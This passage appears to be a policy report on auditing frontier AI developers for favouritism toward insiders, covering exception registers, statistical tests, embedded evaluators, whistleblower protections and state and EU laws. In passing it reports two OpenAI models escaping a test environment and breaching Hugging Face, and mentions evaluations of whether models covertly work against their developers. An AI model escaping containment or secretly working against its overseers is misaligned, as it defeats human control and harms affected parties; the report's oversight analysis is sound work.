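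The auditor should also check each entry in the register against the logs. For each of the 42 exceptions, the logs should show that access began after the approval, that it ended on the expiry date, and that only the named people used it. For each of the 18 refusals, the auditor should check whether the person got access some other way. If an approval is dated after the access it covers, somebody may have added it to make a favour look legitimate.

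At OpenAI, such a comparison might have settled a dispute that lasted for years. If the reported account is right, an auditor with access to the joint safety committee's decisions could have told the directors that the committee had approved one GPT-4 enhancement, not three.

Logs won't show that an investor watched over a tester's shoulder, or that a lawyer decided a rule did not cover a launch. The auditor can look for decisions like the lawyer's by picking several releases and asking which rules staff applied, which they didn't, and who decided.

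### What sixty requests can show

A complete register lets the auditor compare outcomes for requesters who have a tie to the people deciding and those who don't. In the invented company, "connected" requesters are those with such a tie.

| | Granted | Refused | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Connected requesters | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Others | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| All | 42 | 18 | 60 |

Connected requesters succeeded 90 per cent of the time and the others 60 per cent. Luck could produce a gap like this, and Fisher's exact test measures how easily. Imagine that the company had handed out its 42 approvals at random among the 60 requests. Connected requesters would then have received 14 on average. The probability that they would receive exactly k is

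C(42, k) × C(18, 20 − k) ÷ C(60, 20)

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. Adding the results for 18, 19 and 20 approvals gives 0.0129 + 0.0019 + 0.0001, or about 0.015. Chance alone would therefore favour connected requesters this strongly only about 1.5 per cent of the time. (This is not the probability that the company is innocent, which depends on much else.)

The test shows a gap but not its cause. Suppose the auditor divides the requests by purpose and finds this:

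| | Connected requesters | Others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety tests | 17 of 17 granted | 16 of 16 granted |
| Product previews | 1 of 3 granted | 8 of 24 granted |

The totals are the same as before, but the gap disappears within each type of request. The company granted every request to run a safety test and a third of the requests for product previews, from connected and unconnected requesters alike. Connected requesters had a higher approval rate overall because most of them asked to run safety tests.

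This would clear the company only if the requests were labelled honestly. A manager who wants to help a partner can call a product preview a safety test, and the favour then wouldn't show up in the second table, so someone who can't see the names should classify the requests again. Equal success rates wouldn't prove fairness either, because connected requesters might have had weaker cases and still done as well as everybody else.

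Many developers will have too few requests for statistics to help. If connected requesters were granted 3 of 3 requests and others 4 of 7, the gap would be wider than in the example, yet chance would produce it 29 per cent of the time. An auditor with so few cases has to read similar requests side by side. With many cases, an auditor who compares twenty groups at the usual 5 per cent level will find about one "significant" gap by luck. The auditor can avoid this by choosing the comparison before opening the register.

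#### How many exceptions to check

Checking an exception fully means reading the evidence, testing the safeguards and talking to the people involved, so an auditor may check only a sample. Suppose that 4 of the 42 exceptions were improper. A random sample of n exceptions misses all four with probability C(38, n) ÷ C(42, n). A sample of 10 therefore has a 68 per cent chance of including at least one improper exception, and a sample of 20 has a 93 per cent chance.

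Those figures are optimistic because they assume that the auditor recognises every improper exception in the sample. If the auditor recognises only half, the chance of catching one with a sample of 20 falls from 93 to 67 per cent. Sampling is also poor at finding rare favours. If there were only one improper exception, a sample of 20 would probably miss it.

An auditor looking for favouritism can do better by checking all 18 exceptions granted to requesters with known ties and a random sample of the other 24. The second group still needs some checks because people hide ties, and any exceptions granted to undeclared friends will be in that group.

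### Interviews, the report and the follow-up

Interviews help auditors understand what they can't learn from the logs. The most useful people to interview are often those who open accounts and copy files, since they know who asked them to hurry or skip a step. Interviews also show whether staff follow the written procedures. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had documented risk registers and policies for handling incidents. It had not fixed known weaknesses, and attackers used them in a huge data breach in 2017.

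Employees may tell a reviewer things they have not told senior managers, but they also have reasons to keep quiet. Homewood and colleagues list fear of retaliation, confidentiality agreements, and the belief that speaking up will change nothing. They also cite a study in which people were willing to act dishonestly as a group when they shared the reward. That is worrying at a company where most of the staff own shares and an unfavourable audit could delay a launch.

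Private interviews help, especially if the auditor picks some interviewees at random, so that being interviewed doesn't mark anyone as an informer. The auditor can also read staff messages, but employees who expect this may move sensitive conversations to channels that leave no record.

Managers should see a draft of the report to correct factual errors, but they should have no say over its conclusions. The report then goes straight to the board or its safety committee. For the invented company, it would include the two success rates, the five events without an entry, and any access that outlasted its expiry date. Each finding needs a remedy, a deadline and a person responsible other than the person the finding is about. For example, the vice-president who opened the partner's accounts shouldn't be in charge of reviewing partner accounts.

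The board also has to decide whether bad audit findings should delay anything. Homewood and colleagues consider three policies: delay nothing, delay certain actions until the company complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies everywhere. Delaying nothing gives managers little reason to act. Requiring full compliance could hold up a model over a missing signature, which would turn staff against audits and encourage hasty repairs. The middle policy seems best. After learning of the two unrecorded accounts, for instance, the board could stop all new partner access until the auditor has tested a fix. The auditor should repeat the original comparison a few months later instead of accepting a manager's word that the problem is gone.

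### Internal audit or an outside review

Schuett, in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), was among the first to argue that internal audit could check risks that tests of individual models miss. According to Gomez and colleagues, he also foresaw difficulties, including friction with fast release schedules and keeping auditors independent in a company run by its founders. Gomez and colleagues discuss how to set up an internal audit unit, while Homewood and colleagues, who include Schuett, discuss outside reviews. The table combines points from the Gomez and Homewood papers.

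| | Internal audit | Outside compliance review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Potentially complete, since auditors work inside the company's own security | Whatever the company agrees to show |
| Independence | Reports to the board, but its staff are employees | Separate from the company, which usually chooses and pays the reviewer |
| Cost | Salaries, and time to build a team | Fees that rise with the length of the review, plus staff time |
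| Frequency | Yearly for high-risk areas, with automatic checks possible all year | Typically yearly, or after an event such as a release |

Auditors are much better able to find favouritism when they can inspect the evidence themselves. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the danger of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's answers about a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect the underlying sensitive evidence. That can work for a technical argument that many employees would have to distort together, but it works badly for favouritism because the person answering may have granted the favour.

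Companies have reason to limit what outsiders see. Homewood and colleagues describe an Amazon Web Services insider who found a weakness during a security compliance review and later used it to access data from the bank Capital One. They also note that reviews often improve security by finding such weaknesses first. A review of exceptions creates less risk than most, because the reviewer needs names, dates and logs but not the model weights.

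Internal auditors count as insiders in this report if they work under the people they check or hope to join those people's teams later. The board should therefore appoint the head of audit and set their pay, and only the board should be able to dismiss them. An auditor who recently worked on a safety control should wait before auditing it. Paying auditors in cash instead of shares would also help, for the same reason as with safety reviewers.

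Yearly audits may be too slow. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so three could be released between audits. Full audits every quarter would exhaust the people who have to answer the auditors' questions. But software can compare the register with the logs every night and send each unmatched event to the auditors, who can then start a quick review of any serious case. Such reviews take about six to eight weeks in other organisations.

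Exceptions are probably best audited by both an internal team and an outside reviewer. The internal team would run the nightly comparison and know the company well enough to interpret the results. Once a year, the outside reviewer would repeat part of that work and check whether management had pressured the internal team. Doing the internal audit first should also make the outside one cheaper. An accounting firm could do most of the outside review, because matching names and dates takes ordinary audit skills, and an AI evaluation organisation could help on technical points.

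#### What the companies have promised

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve safety frameworks on internal audit and gave seven of them, including OpenAI's and Meta's, 0 per cent. Microsoft got the highest mark, 50 per cent, for placing its framework under the company's independent internal audit, though it was unclear whether the audit covered AI risks or only procedure. Anthropic got 25 per cent, and Google DeepMind and xAI got 10 per cent each. Like the study's other scores, these cover only what the companies promised in writing.

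Promises of outside review were somewhat stronger. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90 per cent for committing to annual external audits of compliance. Anthropic scored 75 per cent for promising reviews about once a year, and lost marks because it limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". That limit is a serious weakness for most safety questions, but it matters less for favouritism, because a procedural review can check whether the right person approved an exception, on permitted grounds and before access began.

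OpenAI scored 50 per cent because it promised outside checks of its security and safeguards but not of whether it followed its framework. All twelve companies scored 0 on another criterion, for whether they had committed not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An outside reviewer who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient this year. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a field experiment on industrial pollution in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013).

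Gujarat required certain plants to commission an environmental audit every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 of these plants for two years. They picked 233 at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random;
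- a central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee;
- technicians measured pollution again at a random sample of the plants an auditor had visited;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust from their chimneys, but independent measurements put the figure at 59 per cent. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time also reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from finding more honest people. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the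 dirtiest plants.

AI developers have the same conflict of interest, since they choose their own reviewers and often pay them. Whether a safeguard was adequate is harder to verify than a pollution reading, because a second technician can repeat the reading, whereas two honest reviewers may disagree about the safeguard. Checking a register against access logs is more like taking a pollution reading. Two competent auditors should find the same five events missing from the register, so a second team could recheck a random fifth of the first team's work and expose a lenient auditor.

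Assigning auditors at random would be difficult because few organisations understand the most advanced models, and a developer can't give secret material to a firm it hasn't vetted. The developer could vet a pool of firms in advance and let someone else pick one at random each year. This would work better for the exceptions audit than for a technical evaluation, because more firms can do it.

A larger difference is that the regulator in Gujarat could punish plants heavily, so an honest report had consequences, while a voluntary review of an AI developer may have none. The experiment also changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. A developer that only moved its auditor's fee into a common fund should not expect false reports to fall by 80 per cent.

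*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between audit work and the industry, in either direction. It also recommends standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a friendly auditor, and urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. A non-profit body would supervise the auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. These proposals address the weakness that the Gujarat experiment exposed, but none has been tested in a comparable trial in AI.

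Brundage and colleagues also rank audits on four levels, by how much confidence they justify. The best current practice reaches the first. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors see more internal information, rely less on what the company tells them, and look at the whole organisation. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and nobody can yet do an audit at the third or fourth. An auditor who finds no favouritism today should therefore state how much of the evidence came from the company's own account.

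### Evaluators who work inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Until then, outside evaluators had mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face breach, because that problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model. This is also a reason to use embedded evaluators to look for favouritism, since testing a model cannot reveal whether someone was given an improper exception.

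#### Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a team from METR this kind of access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, gives the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what they find about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing the redacted content.

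These terms are strong compared with what the companies had apparently wanted. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaking trade secrets. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom for now. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs approval before it publishes.

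Anthropic's choice of Accenture, a large consulting firm, as another evaluator is harder to defend. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own equity in the developer or depend on it financially. But Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation, and the two have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is big enough to survive losing one client, which gives it some independence. But it is also a favoured partner, so it would be a poor choice to audit how Anthropic treats its partners.

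#### OpenAI

The four evaluators that OpenAI announced in November have narrower tasks than METR has at Anthropic, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* explains:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will carry out two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
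- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, and publish what it finds.

The work is also temporary. Apollo Research's six evaluators will stay for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay.

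Critics think this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, was pleased that the programme exists and thought OpenAI had picked credible partners. But he concluded in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge, although it plausibly satisfies the weaker White House accord that OpenAI signed later in September. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

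The limits on conversations would matter most in a search for favouritism. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. So an engineer who wants to report that an executive jumped the queue would probably stay silent. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to more people and have a way to get statements from the company about things they hear informally. Neither option protects an employee who doesn't want managers to know about the conversation.

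Apollo did win some useful protections. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unflattering, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo may also explain publicly what limits it worked under, so readers can judge how much a clean result means.

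None of the four assignments at OpenAI is an audit of exceptions. METR's broader role at Anthropic comes closer, because METR can publish findings about the company's practices. Given the exception records and access logs, its six people could probably make the comparison in a few weeks.

Anthropic withholds customer data, model architecture and legally privileged information from METR. The last restriction is normal, since a company needs to consult its lawyers in confidence, but it could hinder auditors. A lawyer's memo may be the only record of a decision that a safety rule did not apply to a launch. The company could keep the advice private as long as the register shows the decision.

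## Staff reports, legal duties and outside enforcement

An executive who bends a safety rule for a friend may also be able to narrow an audit or tell the board that nothing happened. He has much less control over an employee who saw what he did, or over an outside authority that can punish the company. Staff reports and outside enforcement depend on each other, because an attorney general will rarely learn of a favour unless somebody inside reports it, and an employee has little reason to take that risk if nobody can act on the report.

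### From the employee to someone the accused can't dismiss

In the invented company from the audit example, a vice-president had two accounts opened for a partner's staff, and the exception register has no entry for them. Suppose the engineer who set them up notices the missing entry. She would normally tell her manager, but the manager works for the vice-president and may prefer to call it late paperwork. She could go to the legal department instead, but its lawyers represent the company, not her. If the general counsel reports to the chief executive, a complaint about the chief executive goes no further than someone he can fire.

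An anonymous channel gives little protection when few people know the facts. If only three engineers could have seen the accounts, the vice-president has a one-in-three chance of guessing who complained. The person who receives the report can reduce this risk by locating the accounts in the access logs and treating them as a routine audit finding, so nobody else needs to know about the complaint.

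An accused executive can no longer suppress a report once it reaches someone whose job doesn't depend on him. An independent director has the authority to act but may just ask the chief executive whether the report is true. A head of internal audit whom only the board can dismiss can check the records but can't punish anyone. It would be sensible to send every report about an executive to both on the same day, so that neither can quietly drop it.

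Many employees probably never make a report because they have too much to lose. Suppose the engineer expects $2 million of stock to vest over the next two years and thinks she has a one-in-five chance of being dismissed if she reports. Her expected loss is $400,000. The SEC pays people who expose securities fraud up to 30 per cent of the money it collects, but California's AI law offers no reward. Even if it offered 30 per cent of its maximum fine for one breach of a safety framework, she would receive $300,000, which is less than her expected loss.

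Contracts can add to the fear. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had threatened, in its exit papers, to take away departing staff's vested equity unless they signed a lasting promise not to criticise the company. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause embarrassed him. The company dropped the terms and released most former staff from the promise. But employees who had read those papers before then had good reason to stay quiet, whether or not OpenAI would have carried out the threat.

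### What the developers promise their staff

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the versions in force during 2025, contained the most specific promises. Staff could anonymously report a possible breach to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and Anthropic promised to create a route to the board for complaints about the officer. It also promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop people from raising safety concerns. The policy's weakness is in how it handles complaints about the chief executive, which would go first to the officer who makes release decisions with him.

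OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets any employee report a suspected breach under the company's published Raising Concerns Policy and commits OpenAI to investigate. It names no separate recipient for complaints about the chief executive. Google DeepMind's framework mentions escalation procedures but does not say who receives complaints. xAI's framework of August 2025 refers to protection for employees who warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety, but giving an investor early access would rarely count as one.

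A company can change any of these promises, and its own managers may decide whether it has kept them. Laws now back up some of these promises.

### The laws, the code and the accord

California, New York and Illinois place most duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The table compares the state laws with the European rules and the White House accord.

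| Instrument | Who it covers | Enforcer and maximum penalty | Start | Would it catch a hidden exception for an insider? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developers; a few duties also cover smaller ones | Attorney general; $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 | Only if someone reports it |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Attorney general; $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 | Only if someone reports it, unless the state adds new rules |
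| Illinois, SB 315 | The same | Attorney general; $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 | Possibly, through the yearly audit |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI auditors | SB 813: the state can end an auditor's designation | SB 813 criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Not by themselves |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Act: providers of the most capable general-purpose models; code: companies that sign it | European Commission; €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Only if the Commission asks the right question |
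| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Nobody; no penalty | 29 September 2026 | Only if the companies' auditors look for it |

None of these instruments makes favouritism itself an offence. They can apply only when the favour also breaks a written rule or somebody lies about it. A company that gives an investor early access under the framework's exception for "trusted testers" may have complied with the law.

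### California's SB 53

California's governor vetoed a stricter 2024 bill, SB 1047, that would have regulated the same companies (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Its successor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

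A hidden exception could violate SB 53 twice, because granting it would break the company's framework and later claiming to have followed the framework would be a false statement about compliance. The law exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, which might excuse a company whose spokesperson repeated what an executive had told her, even if the executive had not acted in good faith. It is also unclear whether a chief executive's false statement to his own board would count as a statement by the company.

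The harder problem is finding out when a developer has bent its rules for insiders. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, but they don't have to list exceptions or the people who received access. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what developers should disclose about their internal models.

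The duty to report serious incidents would not cover most favours either. Unauthorised access to a model's weights is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. If an executive gave a friend a copy of the weights, it would not have to be reported until somebody was hurt, and even then he could argue that he had authorised the copy.

SB 53's definition of deployment leaves another gap. A developer must publish a report when it deploys a new model, but giving an outsider access mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count as deployment. In the Halden Robotics example, the vice-president described access for 40 engineers as a safety test. A company that accepted this description could give all 40 access without publishing a report, even though 35 of them would be preparing a product.

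#### Protection for staff

SB 53 bars a developer from punishing a covered employee for reporting a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, and from using a contract to prevent the report. If she sues over retaliation, she has to show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. She can recover her lawyer's fees, and a court can order temporary protection while the case continues.

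SB 53 defines a "covered employee" as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That fits a safety researcher well, but perhaps not an engineer who sets up accounts or an assistant in the partnerships team, who may be the first to see a favour. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations of SB 53. Amendments made before SB 53 passed removed contractors from its whistleblower protections and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly's summary.

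The short list of protected recipients doesn't include journalists or outside evaluators, so an employee who tells METR's team at Anthropic about an improper exception can't rely on this part of SB 53. A report also has to concern a serious danger or a violation of the Act. Someone who reveals a breach of an internal access rule that isn't in the framework may therefore have no protection under the Act.

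SB 53 also requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous reporting channel and to send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. The company must share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company doesn't have to share it with that person, but SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid a colleague from passing it on. If an Anthropic employee accused Dario Amodei, for example, the company would still have to share the report with his sister Daniela, who is also a director. The law also leaves open who runs the channel. An employee worried about someone as senior as Dario Amodei would do better to go to the attorney general.

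From January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised information each year about the staff reports the office has reviewed. A year with no reports could mean that companies are behaving well or that employees are afraid to report, but the totals would at least show whether anyone is reporting to the office.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act repeats most of SB 53, including the requirement that developers follow their own frameworks and the ban on false statements about compliance. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the final version cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. The act has no whistleblower section, so staff in New York depend on the state's general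 labour law.

New York's law differs from California's in two ways that could help against favouritism. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in the framework, while California requires them only to describe how they approach it. New York is also creating an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules and consider new reporting requirements. That office could ask how many exceptions each developer granted and how many went to investors or partners. Without such a rule, New York would be no better than California at finding a hidden exception.

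New York and Illinois will also require a privately held developer to give the state a list of everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it or did so in the past five years. An investigator could compare this list with the names of people who received early access. For a public company the threshold is 50 per cent, so a developer such as Anthropic could omit nearly all its investors after going public.

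Only Illinois requires an audit, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists among the features that set the state apart from the two earlier ones. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it complied with the Act, including the requirement to follow its own framework.

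The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to describe any material deviation and explain the reason for it. This comes closer than any other provision to requiring a company to account for its exceptions. If the auditor compares the access logs with the register and finds the partner's two accounts, the vice-president will need a reason that can go into a report. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls and whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough power.

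An auditor could still miss a hidden exception. It may decide that access for five people wasn't "material", or may never receive the right logs, since the company has to provide only what is "reasonably necessary". The company chooses and pays the auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did, although it can't make payment depend on the result. The Act bars each from having a financial interest in the other but doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm such as Accenture, which has a joint business venture with Anthropic, could serve as Anthropic's Illinois auditor.

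The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. It may remove trade secrets and security details, but not material that is merely embarrassing. The attorney general, who enforces the Act, also receives a redacted copy from the company and so may not see everything the auditor found.

Illinois gives staff weaker protection than California does. SB 315 bans retaliation in similar words, but it doesn't list retaliation as a finable violation or give employees a right to sue. Employees would have to rely on the state's older Whistleblower Act.

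### California's auditor laws, the EU code and the accord

California passed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organisations" by January 2028 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The criteria must cover expertise and conflicts of interest, and the agency must create a procedure for revoking the designation of auditors who fall short. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports.

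Neither would expose a hidden exception by itself, and SB 813 explicitly doesn't require any developer to be audited. Its value may be in supplying auditors for Illinois. It also gives developers some incentive to hire an auditor, because a court can consider an audit in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system.

Outside investigations can also cost more than investigators can easily pay. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). That is 40 per cent of California's maximum fine for a single violation by a developer. A state that wants to test a company's account for itself would have to fund the work or depend on the company's generosity.

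The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the code of practice describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta declined. Delaney and colleagues note that other companies must still show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must tell the European AI Office how they use a model, including its role in building or testing other models. Under the code, signs of a healthy attitude to risk include telling staff about whistleblower protection and not retaliating against them.

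The code's measures against "insider threats" are about theft and sabotage, so an executive who openly instructs staff to help a favoured partner wouldn't fit them well. The European Commission has stronger tools than the American states. It can demand documents, and its fines can reach 3 per cent of turnover, which for a large company is far more than $3 million. But it would have to know that an exception had been made before it could ask about it.

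Signatories to the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, all of which are well suited to looking for favours to insiders. But companies face no legal penalty for failing to create them, and each company can decide whether the auditor reviews exceptions to its safety rules. The accord might matter more if a signatory repeated its promises to investors or customers, who could then sue over a false statement.

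### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

Most disputes about whether companies follow their frameworks have begun with outsiders reading public documents. The most persistent critic is the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. The disputes below show what happens when somebody accuses a developer of breaking its rules, but they are weak evidence of insider favouritism because none involves a claim that a friend or investor benefited.

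In February 2026 the group argued that GPT-5.3-Codex's High rating in cybersecurity required safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour. Gallagher, writing for the group, notes that OpenAI said in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but conceded on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability, and that it had no robust way to measure it.

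OpenAI's reading has some logic, since a misbehaving model is more dangerous the longer it can work alone. But if the company couldn't reliably measure that ability, the model's apparent lack of it was a poor reason to leave out a safeguard. A cautious company would have applied the safeguard and clarified the text afterwards.

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) reported claims that at least one of them had reached OpenAI's Critical level, at which the company had promised to halt further development. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, thought the unreleased model appeared to meet the definition. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, agreed, on a plain reading of the definition, but acknowledged that it requires a model to find flaws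 "of all severity levels" and that the flaws this model used might not have been severe enough.

Johnson also returned to the February dispute. He argued that because the models had reportedly worked on their own for days, OpenAI could no longer claim that long-range autonomy was missing. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's specific questions about the Critical level. It called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review overseen by its Safety and Security Committee. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that another model, Astra, had reached Critical, but this doesn't establish whether the models in the July breach had.

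Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach in September, and the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI developers, although that investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the incident. Neither inquiry is a ruling on whether OpenAI followed its framework. Under SB 53, only California's attorney general could seek a penalty, so the Midas Project can complain but can't sue.

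The outcome of a case might also depend on which document contains the promise. Nolan describes the *Preparedness Framework* as a voluntary commitment, and OpenAI wrote the separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties. If a promise appears only in the voluntary document, breaking it may not violate SB 53, though a false public claim to have kept it could still be illegal.

Google has faced a similar complaint. In February 2026 it updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. Google first told the Midas Project that the earlier evaluations still applied, then said that it had also run additional ones and that these had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week later it released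 Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led Gallagher to suspect that the update had run on a new model. If Google ran the additional tests before launch, publishing the results then would have avoided most of the argument.

### Do legal duties make the rules vaguer?

If a company can be fined for breaking its own rules, its lawyers have a reason to write vague rules that are hard to break. A company that promises two approvals for every copy of the model weights risks a penalty when an executive skips one, but would probably avoid that risk if it had promised only "appropriate controls". Delaney and colleagues confirm that SB 53 and the RAISE Act set no minimum standard for a developer's plan.

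Anthropic's conduct gives this objection some support. It endorsed SB 53, but according to Gallagher, its separate compliance document for that law defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. The more detailed *Responsible Scaling Policy* stayed voluntary, so an executive who granted a friend an exception to it might not break any law.

The fine can't be the whole explanation. Gallagher reported that Anthropic's revenue was approaching a rate of $20 billion a year in early 2026. At that rate, it would take in $1 million in about 26 minutes. Companies probably worry more about bad publicity and private lawsuits. Some of the vagueness also predates the laws. OpenAI left "large-scale internal deployment" undefined in April 2025, five months before California's governor signed SB 53.

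Raising the fines alone could make the problem worse, because each precise promise would become more expensive to break. It would be better to put some precise rules in the law itself. Gallagher cites the writer Dean Ball, who sees SB 53's lack of detailed requirements as arguably a strength, since AI changes too quickly for legislators to choose good technical standards. This is a strong argument against writing test scores into a statute, but a weak one against requiring developers to record every exception, name the person who approved it and keep the access logs for the auditor, because those requirements would remain just as useful as models change.

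New York's new office may be able to introduce some of these measures without another law. Developers would object to the paperwork and the risk of leaks, so the office could begin with confidential yearly totals and ask for individual entries only when the totals look odd.

Congress could override state AI laws, as the White House recommended in March 2026. The recommendation did not include any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. SB 53 already gives way to federal law, and to the terms of any federal contract with a developer where the two strictly conflict. A federal agency that wanted special treatment could therefore try to write it into its contract, and California would have no power to object.
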